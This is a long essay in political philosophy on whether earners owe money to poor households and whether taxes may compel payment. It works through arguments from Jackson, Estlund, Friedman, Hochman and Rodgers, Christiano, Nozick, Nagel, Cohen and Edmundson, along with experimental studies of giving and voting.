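Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, describes a doctor, Jill, choosing among three drugs for her patient, John. Drug A will relieve his condition without quite curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and she cannot tell which. She ought to give him A. Yet if B is in fact the cure, someone who knew all the facts could say that she ought to give him B. Both statements are true because "ought" has two senses. What a person objectively ought to do depends on the facts, and what she subjectively ought to do depends on what she believes or has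 evidence for.

In the subjective sense of "ought", perhaps the tenth earner ought to keep her money, or at least is not irrational to keep it. The households' claim corresponds to the objective sense. They need what is really theirs, just as John needs the drug that will really cure him.

But the tenth earner differs importantly from Jill, who chooses the cautious drug because she knows she is missing a fact. The tenth earner knows all the relevant facts about the households and has no doubts, so if she is mistaken, her mistake is about morality. If she did have doubts, and thought there was a one in three chance that she owed the money, her position would be much more like Jill's, and caution would probably favour paying. She would lose 10 out of 100 if she paid money she didn't owe, whereas if she kept money she did owe, people already short of what they need would go without something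 that was theirs.

A mistake can free someone from blame without making what they did right. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle is not to blame, but the patient had a right to the correct drug and still needs it. When the nurse discovers the error, there is still something for her to put right, even though she was blameless.

Philosophers describe this as the difference between an excuse and a justification. Estlund gives the example of a person who could save lives by crossing a glass bridge thousands of feet above a canyon floor but is too frightened to step onto it. The fear may well excuse the failure, but leaving people to die was still wrong. Fear excuses only a person who cares about those people and is held back by nothing else. Someone who could cross to rescue a cat, or a person of their own race, is held back by something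 worse, such as indifference or prejudice. By the same reasoning, how far sincerity excuses the tenth earner depends on how she formed her opinion. She has a better excuse if she followed an argument like Nozick's where it seemed to lead than if she has never taken an interest in strangers' troubles.

### Bill's rubbish

People may also accept that they have a duty but be unwilling to act on it. Estlund's restaurant owner, Paul, had decent reasons for wanting more money, but another of his characters, Bill, has no such reasons for dumping his household rubbish by the side of the road. Bill is so selfish that he can't bring himself to dispose of it properly, though no illness or phobia prevents him. He argues that he therefore has no duty to do so, which nobody would accept.

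Estlund grants for the sake of argument that people have no duty to do what they are unable to do. But he proposes that a person is able to do something if "were she to try and not give up, she would tend to succeed". Bill easily passes this test, since he would get the bag to the kerb if he tried and did not give up. David Wiens has challenged the claim that a person who cannot bring himself to do something may still be able to do it, and Estlund defends it in *Reply to Wiens* (2015). Whatever the right account of ability, it would be strange if becoming more selfish could make it permissible for a man to litter.

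Now suppose that Nina is standing behind Bill with the same plea, Kim is behind Nina, and the queue includes everyone alive. Estlund argues that if selfishness does not release Bill, it does not release any of the others, however long the queue is. So even if selfishness is part of human nature, that does not refute a theory of justice that requires people to be less selfish. If it did, a natural tendency to cruelty would be a good argument against duties not to be cruel.

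On this view, there are still limits to what justice can require. A principle that made decent, happy lives impossible for those who followed it would be a bad one, and Estlund allows that requirements can be unreasonably demanding. Parents might refuse to hand over their babies to a state nursery like the one Plato imagined. Estlund argues that if they are right to refuse, it is not because most parents feel that way. Plato's theory might be flawed for some other reason, or there might be a moral case for letting parents favour their own children, whether or not they typically do. The tenth earner could therefore argue that 10 is too much to require, but she would have to point to what she would lose by paying it, because her reluctance to pay is not evidence of a heavy burden.

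### Whom such a theory can guide

Critics object that a theory guides nobody if it demands what people will never do. Estlund replies with Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example of Professor Procrastinate. A journal invites the professor to review a book, but if he accepts, he will never write the review. He ought to accept and write it. Perhaps he also ought not to accept, since he won't write it and the editor could ask someone else. Nobody denies that he has the first duty just because it doesn't settle whether he should accept. In the same way, justice might require a society to adopt Carens's equal incomes and work as hard as before, although adopting them would be foolish if people would then slack off.

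This is a good defence of the duty's existence, but a weaker defence of its usefulness. The professor could write the review by himself, whereas no single citizen can make a society adopt a scheme and comply with it. Legislators have to deal with the ten earners as they are. Estlund accepts this, and says that proposals for actual institutions must take account of how people will behave. The demanding standard can still help legislators, because they can use it to see that 100 is due and that voluntary giving leaves 30 unpaid. They would see no shortfall if they lowered the standard to the 70 that people were willing to give.

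A more awkward problem is that the duty cannot guide the tenth earner while she denies having it. One response is to talk only about what people ought to do given their beliefs, which sounds easier to follow. The philosopher Fred Feldman, who also discusses Jill and her three drugs, argues that utilitarians who worry that their theory is impractical will not solve the problem by making a similar move and telling people to maximise expected benefits instead of actual ones. The move would also remove any reason for the tenth earner to think again, because she can sensibly ask whether she is wrong about the 10 only if the answer does not depend on what she already thinks.

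### Two people who each owe 10

The ninth earner thinks that he ought to pay but never gets round to it, while the tenth thinks that she has nothing to pay. On this view they owe the same amount, and each household goes without 2 because of him and another 2 because of her. They differ in how much we should blame them, and he may deserve more blame even though his opinion is correct. If he has only mislaid the form, he has a modest excuse. After several years he looks more like Bill, because he could have sent the money in five minutes and evidently didn't care enough. She may at least have tried to work out what was right.

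Suppose five years go by without a tax and then the tenth earner changes her mind. If her duty began with her new belief, or if she has only now joined an agreement of Harman's kind, she can send her first 10 and be up to date. If she owed the households the money all along, she is 50 behind, and so is the ninth earner. On Kant's argument, it is the state that has let the households down, because it should have been collecting the money during those years.

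## Whether people who accept a duty still need to be compelled

A tax would have collected the ninth earner's 10 every year, and he agrees that he owes it. Opponents of redistribution often reply that people like him don't need a tax, because nothing stops them from paying. In 2011 the investor Warren Buffett wrote that most of the mega-rich people he knew wouldn't mind being told to pay more. Frank Hill, a wealth manager, answered such people in 2019: "Just pay more taxes right now if you want to." Mollerstrom, Strulov-Shlain and Taubinsky (2021), in *Preferences for Giving Versus Preferences for Redistribution*, quote both men and point out that Hill, in charging such people with hypocrisy, assumes that wanting to give is the same as wanting everyone to give.

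Hill's remark is half of a libertarian argument that we can call the challenge of charity. The argument holds that people who favour redistribution are free to give, and that nobody may force the rest. The part about force concerns the tenth earner, and the part about giving concerns the other nine. The part about giving fails if willing people can have good reasons to want a law that makes them pay.

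### Why willing people hold back

Suppose all ten earners care about the households, though less than they care about themselves. Each thinks it worth 3 of their own money for the households to get another 10, whoever provides it. An earner who pays alone loses 10 for something worth 3, and so ends up 7 worse off. If all ten pay, each loses 10 but the households get 100, which is worth 30 to each earner, so each ends up 20 better off. Everyone prefers that to nobody paying. But an earner who keeps the 10 while the other nine pay ends up 27 better off. Whatever the others do, each earner does better by not paying, and if they all reason this way, the households get nothing. This is the free-rider problem. A free rider benefits from what others pay for without contributing.

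The eighth earner has a different difficulty. He would be ashamed to keep his money while the others paid, and we can treat that shame as equivalent to losing 15.

| What an earner does | Nobody else pays | The other nine pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 10 | −7 | 20 |
| Keeps it, without shame | 0 | 27 |
| Keeps it, and is ashamed if the others have paid | 0 | 12 |

The eighth earner now does best by paying if the others pay and by keeping his money if they don't. This is the assurance problem, in which people are willing to contribute only if they are confident that enough others will. If the other nine reliably promised to pay, he would pay too, whereas a free rider would still keep his money.

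The last two rows show the difference that accepting a duty can make. Someone who merely likes to see poverty fall is tempted to let others pay, but someone who accepts a duty to do their share may only want to know that others are doing theirs. The seven who pay anyway evidently accept a duty that doesn't depend on knowing this. An automatic tax would spare the ninth person from having to decide, which was also one reason Thomas Nagel preferred taxes to appeals to generosity.

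### Friedman's reluctant tax

Milton Friedman, the free-market economist, thought that problems like these justified taxing people to relieve poverty. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), he considered private charity in many ways the best remedy. But he noted that because the sight of poverty distressed him, he benefited equally from its relief whoever paid for it. People might all be willing to contribute, he wrote, "provided everyone else did". Neighbours in a small community can put pressure on anyone who holds back, but they mostly can't in a large, impersonal one, so he accepted that the state should put a floor under everyone's standard of living.

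Friedman proposed to do this with a negative income tax. At the time, an American paid no federal income tax on the first $600 of income. He suggested that if someone earned less than that, the government should pay them half the difference. Someone with no income would receive $300. Someone who earned $200 would be $400 short and receive $200, for a total of $400, so people would always have more money if they earned more.

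Friedman did not think poor people had a claim to this money. He saw no way to set the level of the floor except by how much tax "the great bulk of us" were willing to pay for it. He approved of the tax as a more effective way for people to get something they already wanted, but "with regret", because it replaced voluntary action with compulsion. He rejected taking from some to give to others in the name of justice because he thought doing so was incompatible with freedom.

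Friedman's argument works well for the eighth earner, who wants the tax for the reason he gave. It does not cover the tenth, who is not part of the great bulk. Friedman worried that a majority might use the scheme to vote itself money from an unwilling minority, and the only protection he could suggest was the voters' self-restraint. But an unwilling minority exists even when the majority is generous. He didn't explain why the other nine may spend the tenth earner's 10 on a goal she doesn't share.

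### Mutt and Jeff

The economists Hochman and Rodgers (1969) turned the idea into a theory in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*. They imagined Mutt, who has $10,000 a year, and Jeff, who has $3,000. Mutt is happier when Jeff has more. Up to some point, then, moving a dollar from Mutt to Jeff makes both better off, so failing to move it is inefficient. On this theory, the transfers should stop when Mutt would value another dollar as much in his own pocket as in Jeff's.

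If a society had only two people, a richer one who wanted to help the poorer one could hand over the money. In a large society, each person who wants to help the poor can wait for others to do it. Relief of poverty is then a public good, like national defence, because people benefit from it whether or not they have paid. Hochman and Rodgers concluded that people would "choose to compel themselves" to help the poor, as they do to pay for other public goods.

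They illustrated such a tax with a community of five people, with incomes of $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000. Everyone wants to give each poorer person 5 per cent of the difference between their incomes. The richest therefore pays $500, or 10 per cent of income. The next pays 7.5 per cent, the next 5 and the next 2.5, while the poorest pays nothing and receives $500. These rates rise with income and give the taxpayers what they want, although nobody has appealed to justice or compared one person's happiness with another's.

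The tax gives all of them what they want only because Hochman and Rodgers assumed that everyone has the same tastes. They called this assumption unrealistic and admitted that any real tax would fall partly on people who do not care about Jeff. American taxes and benefits in 1960 also did not fit their calculations very well. Families with about $800 a year should have gained the most, but they gained $441 while families with about $2,500 gained $1,110. Perhaps private charity was helping the rural poor, or the poorest families had too little political power to get more. Hochman and Rodgers also thought the statistics might be misleading.

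Hochman and Rodgers' theory has a more basic limitation as a theory of fairness, which is that what Jeff should get depends on what Mutt wants for him. If Mutt lost interest in Jeff, the efficient transfer would fall to zero, even though Jeff would be just as poor. Hochman and Rodgers acknowledged that the efficient amount might not seem "enough", and they did not say that society should follow this rule alone. Their theory gives the willing earners a reason to support a tax, but it doesn't establish whether the households have a right to the money.

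### A thousand nobles and a million peasants

In 2020, Paul Christiano, an American computer scientist, used an imaginary kingdom of a million peasants and a thousand nobles to explain how people can strongly want a tax and yet give nothing. Each noble has the income of 10,000 peasants and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants put together. Welfare is logarithmic in income, so an extra coin adds a ten-thousandth as much to a noble's welfare as to a peasant's.

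A coin therefore does 10,000 times as much good in a peasant's hands as in a noble's. But a noble who divides his concern for the peasants among a million of them cares only a millionth as much about any one peasant as about himself. To him, the gift is worth 10,000 divided by 1,000,000, or a hundredth of what it costs him, so he keeps the coin. If the king proposes a levy of one coin on every noble, each noble still pays only one coin, but the peasants receive a thousand. To each noble, the levy is worth a thousand times a hundredth, or ten times what he pays. All the nobles can sincerely support the levy although none of them would give a coin without it, and Frank Hill would be wrong to call them hypocrites.

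The return is tenfold only for the first coin, because as the levy grows, the nobles miss each further coin more and the peasants need it less. If the nobles pay a share *t* of their incomes, each noble keeps 10,000(1 − *t*) and each peasant has 1 + 10*t*. A noble's satisfaction is the logarithm of his own income plus the average logarithm of the peasants' incomes, and it is highest when the levy is 45 per cent.

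| Levy on nobles | Each noble keeps | Each peasant has | How nobles rate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1 | Starting point |
| 45 per cent | 5,500 | 5.5 | Best |
| 90 per cent | 1,000 | 10 | Same as no levy |

Christiano wrote that the nobles would prefer a 90 per cent tax, but that is roughly the highest rate they would tolerate, and they would choose a lower one. Elsewhere he said that his argument supports rates of around 50 per cent, not 99, which fits the calculation better. At 45 per cent, each noble is still a thousand times richer than each peasant. Although every noble is delighted with that rate, an egalitarian like Cohen would find it hard to call the result fair.

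The result also depends on how many nobles there are and how much they care about the peasants. With fifty nobles instead of a thousand, the first coin of the levy would return only half its cost, and they would vote against it. If the thousand nobles cared a hundred times as much, they would be on the verge of giving without a levy. If they cared less than a tenth as much, they would reject the levy too. Between these limits, a thousandfold range of concern, they would support a levy but give nothing by themselves. The range is wider still in a country with millions of taxpayers, and many people very likely fall within it.

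Real people differ in how much they care, though, so a few nobles would already be giving and a few would lose from the levy. Christiano was willing in principle to exempt purely selfish people from the levy, but saw that the state can't just ask people whether they want to pay. He left out the possibility that nobles would work or invest less if they kept only 55 per cent of their income, and he didn't say where the nobles got their money. If they had taken it from the peasants by force, the levy would not be a shared act of generosity, and Nozick himself would want them to give it back.

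Milton Friedman's son David, who would abolish the state, argued that if most people want to feed the hungry, "some kind soul will give the hungry man a meal anyway". This is believable if there is one hungry man, but the kingdom has a million, and a noble who fed one of them would pay a hundred times what feeding that person was worth to him.

### Nozick's money orders

Nozick considered this kind of argument, citing Hochman and Rodgers, in a short passage on philanthropy in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined a country in which everyone who pays for redistribution supports it. To save on administration, the government makes each rich person send a monthly money order to one poor person's post office box, and neither knows who the other is. Then the government stops requiring the payments. Nozick asked why anyone should stop sending the money, since each money order would still help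 the same person as much as before.

Nozick thought a person might stop giving either because the gift now achieved less or because it now required a greater sacrifice. He was scornful of the idea that a gift achieves less if the giver wants poverty abolished altogether and sees no point in relieving one person's. Reducing an evil from two cases to one, he wrote, is as important as reducing it from one to none, and only an ideologue would deny it. He had more respect for the argument that poor people's troubles make one another worse, so that helping one household on a bad street does little unless somebody helps the neighbours too. But he pointed out that this gives people a reason not to start alone, and no reason to stop while others continue. People who want a tax could therefore organise a joint start instead.

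Giving might be harder when others get away with giving nothing, because the giver feels like a "sucker". The giver also falls behind those who don't give, which can matter when they compete for the same things. If everyone would rather give as long as the rest do, Nozick's remedy was for them all to sign a contract to give on that condition.

Nozick's scheme removes some excuses for not giving. With one recipient for each giver, nobody can say that their money is too little to matter or that someone else will look after that person. But the nobles would still stop sending their money orders if the law were repealed. Nozick assumed that what a person's own payment achieves under the compulsory scheme is worth that payment to them. This is false in the kingdom. A noble values the combined effect of all thousand payments at ten times his own payment, and without the law, his payment no longer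 comes with the other 999. A person can support a law for its combined effect without thinking that their own contribution would be worth making alone.

For the same reason, Nozick was too quick to say that nobody would want to stay out of the scheme while the others gave. Each noble would like that best, because he would keep his coin and still enjoy the effect of the other 999 nobles' gifts, which he values at almost ten coins.

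### Agreements to give if others give

*Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, explains why contracts of the kind Nozick suggested tend to fail in large groups. If a contract takes effect only when everybody signs, everyone has a good reason to sign, but one stubborn or forgetful person can block it. If it takes effect when 90 per cent sign, a few people can refuse without blocking it, which gives everyone a reason to refuse.

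One of the paper's calculations happens to use the same numbers as the first coin in Christiano's kingdom. A thousand people each value a dollar spent on a shared goal at one cent. A contract commits everyone who signs it to pay $1 if at least 900 people sign. If it succeeds, everyone gets $9 worth of what they want, and those who signed pay only $1. But a signature makes a difference only if exactly 899 others have signed, because with fewer the contract fails anyway and with more it succeeds anyway. When people weigh these chances and all follow the same strategy, each signs with a probability of about 89.5 per cent, and the contract succeeds about one time in three. For 100 million people who would each gain $900 for a payment of $1, Forethought puts the chance of success at 0.001 per cent.

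The calculation assumes that people are identical and decide once, without knowing what the others will do. If 900 particular nobles knew that the contract depended on every one of them, they would all want to sign. The other hundred would then benefit without contributing, so each noble would try to be one of the hundred. Paying people a small bonus if they sign and the contract fails does not help much either, because people are tempted not to sign when they hope it will succeed without them. Forethought accepts that agreements with several rounds might work better, but considers taxation the best method so far.

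People who accept a duty to do their share differ somewhat from the people in this model, who care about the goal but feel no shame at leaving it to others. In the earlier table, the people in the model would get 27 by holding back, while the eighth earner would get only 12. He has no wish to escape a contract, but he needs one he can trust. Ten people who know each other can probably arrange one. A million strangers would find it harder, even if most of them were as decent as he is, because none of them could tell how many of the others were free riders.

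### The eighth earner and the one who refuses

Nozick knew that some people would not sign the contract. They are not free riders, he wrote, because "they don't care about the ride at all". He thought it would be wrong to force them, and he advised those who want a tax to persuade people to ignore the few who refuse. The eighth earner insists that all the others pay, so he is the one tax supporters would have to persuade. Should he sign with the seven and the ninth if the tenth stays out?

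That depends on why he insists on everyone. He may believe that partial relief is useless, perhaps because a landlord will evict any household that is even 2 short. In that case Nozick's advice is good. Nine signatories could close the gap by each paying 11.1 instead of 10, so the tenth earner's refusal would cost the eighth only 1.1.

He may instead resent being a sucker if he pays and the tenth earner doesn't. This is understandable, but the households have done nothing to deserve losing his contribution. They could ask him, as Cohen's pensioner asked the lawyer, why he won't pay when he would be comfortable either way. Her refusal explains his resentment but is a poor reason to leave them short. If he accepts that they have a claim to his 10, he can pay it and still resent her.

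His position is stronger if he and the tenth earner are bidding for the same flat. If he pays, he has 90 to bid with and she has 100. He has not misunderstood anything, so nobody can talk him out of his worry, and a contract that leaves her out can't remove it. A tax would leave both of them with 90. Without the tax, her refusal costs the households 20 instead of 10, because they lose his money as well as hers.

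So people who accept the duty can sometimes have good reason to want a general tax, and telling them to give is not a sufficient answer. But the tax would protect the eighth earner's chances of getting the flat by taking money from the tenth, who can fairly ask why his chances are her responsibility. If she owes the 10 anyway, the tax only collects her debt while reassuring him. The arguments from Friedman to Christiano don't show that she owes it, because they explain only why people who want to help need a law, and she doesn't want to help.

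The others could choose to be compelled. Nozick remarked that people who will help only as part of a complete solution should favour a compulsory scheme limited to people like themselves. An opt-in tax would be a version of this, though free riders would stay out and the eighth earner would notice that they had. A general tax would also save the seven from wondering whether to cover for the rest.

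### Norway's voluntary tax

Norway's scheme for paying extra tax is an imperfect test of whether people who accept a duty will meet it without being compelled. People had paid in $1,325, about a fortieth of a cent per resident. We should expect such a small total if Norwegians were like the nobles or the eighth earner, though Hill might take it as proof that people who call for higher taxes do not mean it. Someone who paid extra had no assurance that anyone else would, and a few hundred kroner make no visible difference to a national budget. The money also went to the state rather than directly to poor households, so people who wanted to help the poor had better ways to do it.

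To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to let the same people choose between paying alone and voting to require everyone to pay. The Norwegian scheme offered only the first option. It shows that voluntary payments cannot replace a tax, which few people doubted, but it provides very little evidence about what Norwegians think they owe.

### Giving and voting with real money

In a 2017 online experiment with 1,600 people, Mollerstrom and colleagues offered participants both voluntary giving and a vote on compulsory giving. Half the participants were in groups of 4 and half in groups of 200. In every group, half the members were "rich", with 350 cents, and half were "poor", with 10 cents. Before learning which they were, participants said what they would do if they were rich. They could pay to send 100 cents to a single poor player, or to split 100 cents equally among all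 the poor players, who would get 50 cents each in the small groups and 1 cent each in the large ones. They could also vote on whether every rich player should pay for every poor player to get 100 cents, which would happen if at least half the rich voted for it. Each choice cost 80, 100 or 120 cents. One decision, picked at random, determined what people actually received.

The percentages below are averages over the three prices. They cover the 1,307 participants who understood the instructions and never gave more readily at a higher price than at a lower one; the results for all 1,600 were similar.

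| Choice | Groups of 4 | Groups of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for a transfer from all the rich to all the poor | 50.9% | 48.9% |
| Give to one poor player, described as a partner | 50.6% | 48.7% |
| Give to one poor player, described as chosen at random | 43.1% | 34.4% |
| Give to all the poor players equally | 33.4% | 15.1% |

In the large groups, people were more than three times as likely to vote for the transfer as to make a gift to all the poor, though both would cost them the same. This is good evidence against Hill's assumption. People voted for the transfer about equally often in the small groups, where there were only two rich players and a single vote in favour was enough to make both of them pay. If people in the large groups had voted for it because one vote among a hundred rarely decides anything, they should have voted for it more often than people in the small groups did.

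The second row of the table gives Nozick more support. When the experimenters gave each rich player a poor "partner", people gave as readily as they voted, even in groups of 200. The computer made sure that no poor player received more than one such gift, so a giver knew that nobody else would help that person. This is very close to Nozick's scheme of money orders. The result suggests that, at least for sums of about a dollar, charities could get much of the support that a tax would have by matching each donor with a recipient. But giving in the large groups fell from 48.7 to 34.4 per cent when the experimenters called the same recipient a randomly chosen player instead of a partner. The five households would not want their rent to depend on a motive that weakens so easily.

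Participants in the experiment were also far from the agreement that Hochman and Rodgers assumed. About 36 per cent kept their money in all nine decisions, and only 12 per cent chose to help in all nine. Support for the transfer was around half, so voting for it meant voting to make many unwilling people pay. Mollerstrom and colleagues did not ask those people why they refused, so we do not know how many were selfish and how many, like the tenth earner, thought they owed nothing. The rich players had also done nothing to earn their 350 cents, so someone who thinks people have a special right to what they earn could consistently vote for the transfer in this game and against an income tax.

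People sometimes cooperate more in larger groups. In the experiments in *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014), each participant had 10 cents to keep or put into a common pot, and every cent in the pot paid half a cent to each member of the group. A selfish player does best by keeping the money, whatever the size of the group. Yet people contributed more in groups of forty than in groups of four. If everyone contributed, each member would get 20 cents in a group of four and $2 in a group of forty, so the larger group had far more to gain by cooperating. In a different game, a many-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell as the group grew. People seem to be discouraged by being unable to achieve much, as when they split a dollar among a hundred strangers, rather than by the size of the group itself.

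### Does a tax spoil the pleasure of giving?

In a 2007 study, William Harbaugh, Ulrich Mayr and Daniel Burghart gave 19 women $100 each and scanned their brains while some of the money went to a food bank. Some transfers were compulsory, like a tax, and the women could accept or refuse others. Even the compulsory transfers produced activity in parts of the brain associated with reward. Voluntary giving produced more, and the women whose brains responded more strongly to the food bank's gains tended to give more.

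This fits the idea that people can care about the result, no matter who causes it, and also enjoy being the one who gives. A tax on the seven willing earners might then take away only some of their satisfaction. The study was small, and the women were spending money the researchers had just given them. More importantly, a pleasant feeling doesn't show that a transfer is fair. Some people would presumably enjoy seeing a rich neighbour pay more than he owes, and others hate paying debts they know are real.

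### Can willing givers weaken support for redistribution?

If people give freely, they may also see less need for taxes. *Individual Morality and Inequality* (López-Cantor, 2025) explores this with a mathematical model of two societies that differ only in how people decide what to contribute to a public good, such as a clean environment. People in one society follow their own interests, while those in the other follow a rule inspired by Kant and contribute what would be right if everyone did the same. Under this rule, the earner who values each 10 contributed at 3 no longer has a reason to free-ride, because they compare paying 10 with the 30 they would get if all ten people paid.

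In the self-interested society, voters want high taxes, mainly to pay for the public good. In the moral society, voluntary contributions already pay for it. People there vote for lower taxes, since taxation has costs of its own, and all the revenue goes to redistribution. The poor can still be worse off in the moral society, because the lower tax may raise less for redistribution than the self-interested society would spend on it, and because they also contribute to the public good. In López-Cantor's simulations with income data from 193 countries, the moral society was more unequal in 34.3 per cent of cases on the most cautious assumptions. Among the countries with the most unequal incomes before tax, the figure was 54.3 per cent.

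The model's citizens are moral about the public good and vote in their own interests on everything else. None of them accepts a duty to the poor, so the model does not show that people who accept such a duty oppose taxes for the poor. López-Cantor also reports that, across 78 countries, support for redistribution tends to be lower where people are more willing to pay for the environment. But this compares national averages, so it doesn't tell us whether the people who would pay for the environment are the ones who oppose redistribution. The paper itself cites Enke and colleagues, who found that individuals with more universalist moral values are more likely both to give voluntarily and to support left-leaning politics.

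## Whether people may be made to pay what they have no duty to give unforced

Frank Hill told people who want higher taxes to pay the extra now. Thomas Nagel had offered them a reply decades earlier, in his 1975 review of Nozick. Nozick had argued that if helping the poor mattered so much, private charity could do it, so the only reason to prefer a tax was to force unwilling people to give. Nagel answered that someone who would gladly pay the tax can reasonably refuse to give the same sum without one. He accepted that the law may not enforce every duty, but he thought it can also be right to force people to do something they would have no duty to do unforced, such as supporting the poor. If he was right, the tenth earner could be correct that she has no duty to send the households 10, and the state could still tax her to raise it.

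Nagel gave two reasons. People who give on their own have no assurance that others will do the same, and they may fall behind those who keep their money. It is also hard to make oneself give money away. Asking for gifts therefore makes what Nagel called "excessive demands on the will", which a tax avoids because it doesn't require people to decide to give.

### Cheques and bank orders

Cohen grew up in a communist home, became a fairly well-paid professor, and gave away only a fraction of his income. In *Political Philosophy and Personal Behavior*, a lecture in his book *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), he asked how rich people who think inequality unjust can keep their money and still believe they live up to their principles. He remembered a 1970s radio phone-in in which a caller asked Harold Lever, a millionaire Labour politician, why he did not pay off his party's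 debts himself. Lever did not answer, and the presenter did not seem to think he should. Cohen thought the question deserved an answer, and one of the answers he examined was Nagel's argument.

He first set aside a different thought, that someone might want a tax because they know they might not give without one. That person has a sensible reason to want a tax, but they are admitting a fault, and their reason cannot justify keeping the money when there is no tax.

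Cohen then distinguished the cost of an action from its difficulty. Threading a needle is difficult but costs nothing, while writing a cheque for $5,000 is easy but costs a great deal. Difficulty alone does not release people from doing what they can, though a high enough cost may. But a gift of 10 and a tax of 10 both cost the earner 10, and the only extra cost of the gift is the unpleasantness of making oneself give. Cohen agreed that this unpleasantness is real, because the thought of losing the money can make the decision painful. He thought it was small, and that people exaggerate it by confusing it with the loss of the money itself.

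He illustrated this with a soldier whose comrade will die unless the soldier loses a foot. Sawing through your own foot is much harder than letting someone else do it, since you have to keep going through the pain. But suppose a powered blade will cut off the foot five minutes after somebody presses a button. If you agree that your comrade has a claim to your foot, having someone else press the button will not be much of a relief. Cohen thought giving money was like pressing the button. People also don't have to decide again every payday, because a standing order will make the payments automatically.

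Cohen's last argument against Nagel's point about the will used a thought experiment that Martin Wilkinson helped him design. A voter finds a bank order form next to the ballot paper. A vote for the Equality Party will count only if it is the casting vote, and the bank order will take effect only if the party loses. The party's tax and the bank order would take the same sum. Someone willing to cast the vote therefore cannot refuse to sign on the ground that signing is too hard. Cohen called this point "devastating", and it is devastating against people who support the tax, but it has no force against the tenth earner, who would vote against the party. It also does not answer Nagel's other reason, since everyone pays if the party wins but only those who signed pay if it loses.

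Nagel was right that two equally expensive demands can differ in how hard they are to meet. *Demandingness and Opt-in vs Opt-out sacrifices* (2015), a blog post, describes a credit union that wants to send half of its members' savings to effective charities. In one version, members must fill in a form to make the transfer, and in the other, to stop it. For someone who dreads paperwork, a duty to opt in seems more demanding than a duty not to opt out, although the money is the same. One reader replied that the opt-out scheme was coercive enough to resist on principle, and the post's author agreed that it is difficult to find a good pair of cases. But even if the comparison is sound, it doesn't help Nagel much. Once an earner has signed a standing order, she can keep giving by not cancelling it, which is the easier kind of demand, so the only burden left on her will is the unpleasantness of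 filling in the form once.

Some reasons to spare people from appeals for money apply whether or not they have a duty to give. Martin and Munoz-Darde, in *Beggar Your Neighbour (Or Why You Do Want to Pay your Taxes)*, compare charitable fundraising with begging, which burdens both those who ask and those who are asked. If the five households had to knock on ten doors every winter, they would have to display their need, and the earners would have to keep deciding whether to turn them away. A tax would spare everyone this embarrassment, including earners who know they owe the money.

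### Molly's bicycle

Cohen took Nagel's worry about relative disadvantage more seriously. Suppose Johnny's father buys him a new bicycle, and Molly's father, who has given his money away, has to explain to her why she can't have one. Unlike a poor parent, he would be refusing her something he could have bought and that her friends' parents do buy. She may also grow up to reject the egalitarian beliefs for which he made her go without. Under a general tax, or if everyone like him gave, he would not have to single out his own child.

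An unequal society also has no guaranteed minimum to protect people from bad luck. Cohen accepted that a rich egalitarian might therefore save for his children, or even pay for private schooling, so that they would not end up worse off than they would be in an equal society. He thought these considerations had "some substance" but did not try to say how much. He also gave some weight to the complaint that people used to wealth find it hard to be poor with dignity. But that complaint applies equally to a tax that makes them poor, so it cannot justify accepting the tax while refusing to give.

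Cohen was discussing people who might give away most of what they had, but the ten earners are considering giving a tenth, and anyone who pays will still have 90. Molly can still have her bicycle, though perhaps a cheaper one. The disadvantage matters more when people compete for something scarce, like the flat that the eighth and tenth earners both want. A standing order would not remove that disadvantage.

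### Edmundson's test

Edmundson turned Nagel's claim into three propositions and looked for a case in which all of them are true:

1. A moral principle requires others to make a person do something.
2. Nobody makes the person do it.
3. The person has no duty to do it.

He came to believe that there are no cases in which people may be forced to pay what they have no duty to give voluntarily, at least none that would comfort a rich person who favours redistribution. He thought that reasons strong enough to justify overriding someone's liberty must also give that person a duty. He granted that reasons for influencing people in weaker ways need not create a duty. For example, hosts should get their guests to relax, but a guest who stays tense has not failed in a duty.

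In his test, Edmundson counted a donation of the same size as a substitute for the tax, because nobody can pay a tax that does not exist. He used the objective sense of "ought", in which Jackson's doctor ought to give the drug that is in fact the cure. He also counted a duty even if something weightier overrides it. So if Molly's father ought to give, but ought even more to pay for an operation she needs, he still has a duty to give, and the third proposition is false.

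Edmundson's hardest case of an excessive demand is a soldier who discovers on the battlefield that his best friend is a traitor and an immediate danger to the unit. Their officer ought to order him to shoot, but does not. Edmundson thought the soldier had a duty to shoot even without the order. If a shell killed the officer and left the soldier in command, he thought, the soldier's duty would be clear, and it must have been the same a minute earlier. Some people would say that the soldier has no duty without the order, because only the order would make the killing not fully his own act. Readers may doubt Edmundson's conclusion too, since people do seem to feel less responsible when they act under orders, but few of them would need that relief to give money.

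As an example of futility, he imagined a badly polluted river. The authorities ought to stop everyone from dumping things in it, but they do nothing, and Jonathan is tired of carrying a bag of orange peel. If one more bag makes no difference, there is no point in stopping Jonathan in particular. If the river can recover only when nearly everyone stops dumping, and that is a reason to stop Jonathan, it is also a reason for him not to dump his bag. Money is a simpler case because a single gift does some good. The first 10 that any earner gives provides each household with 2.

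Edmundson dealt with lack of assurance in a similar way. Suppose an earner has a duty to do his share only if enough others will do theirs. If they won't, he has no duty, but Edmundson argued that the same principle then cannot justify forcing him. If they will, others may force him, but he also has the duty.

This argument does not fit Nagel's case, because he was defending a tax on everybody, which provides the missing assurance that others will pay. It would be a good argument if the state were deciding whether to force one person to pay while everyone else did as they liked. A parliament can therefore have good reason to make ten people pay even if none of them had a duty to pay alone. Edmundson could reply that the law should make each of them pay *along with the others*, and that each already has a duty to do that if the others will. The three propositions would then not all be true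 of the same action. But Nagel could accept this description and still have most of what he wanted, because people in the eighth earner's position would owe nothing until the tax came in.

Edmundson illustrates relative disadvantage with Oliver, a pickpocket in a neighbourhood of prosperous thieves. Oliver has come to think that stealing is wrong and that the police should stop it, but they show no sign of doing so. If he alone gives it up, his family will be poorer than their neighbours and his children will lose the schooling that might have let them live honestly. Even so, he must stop. This is obviously right, because he is taking other people's money. The same reasoning applies to the tenth earner only if her 10 already belongs to the households. Some philosophers believe it does, but Nagel's claim does not assume this.

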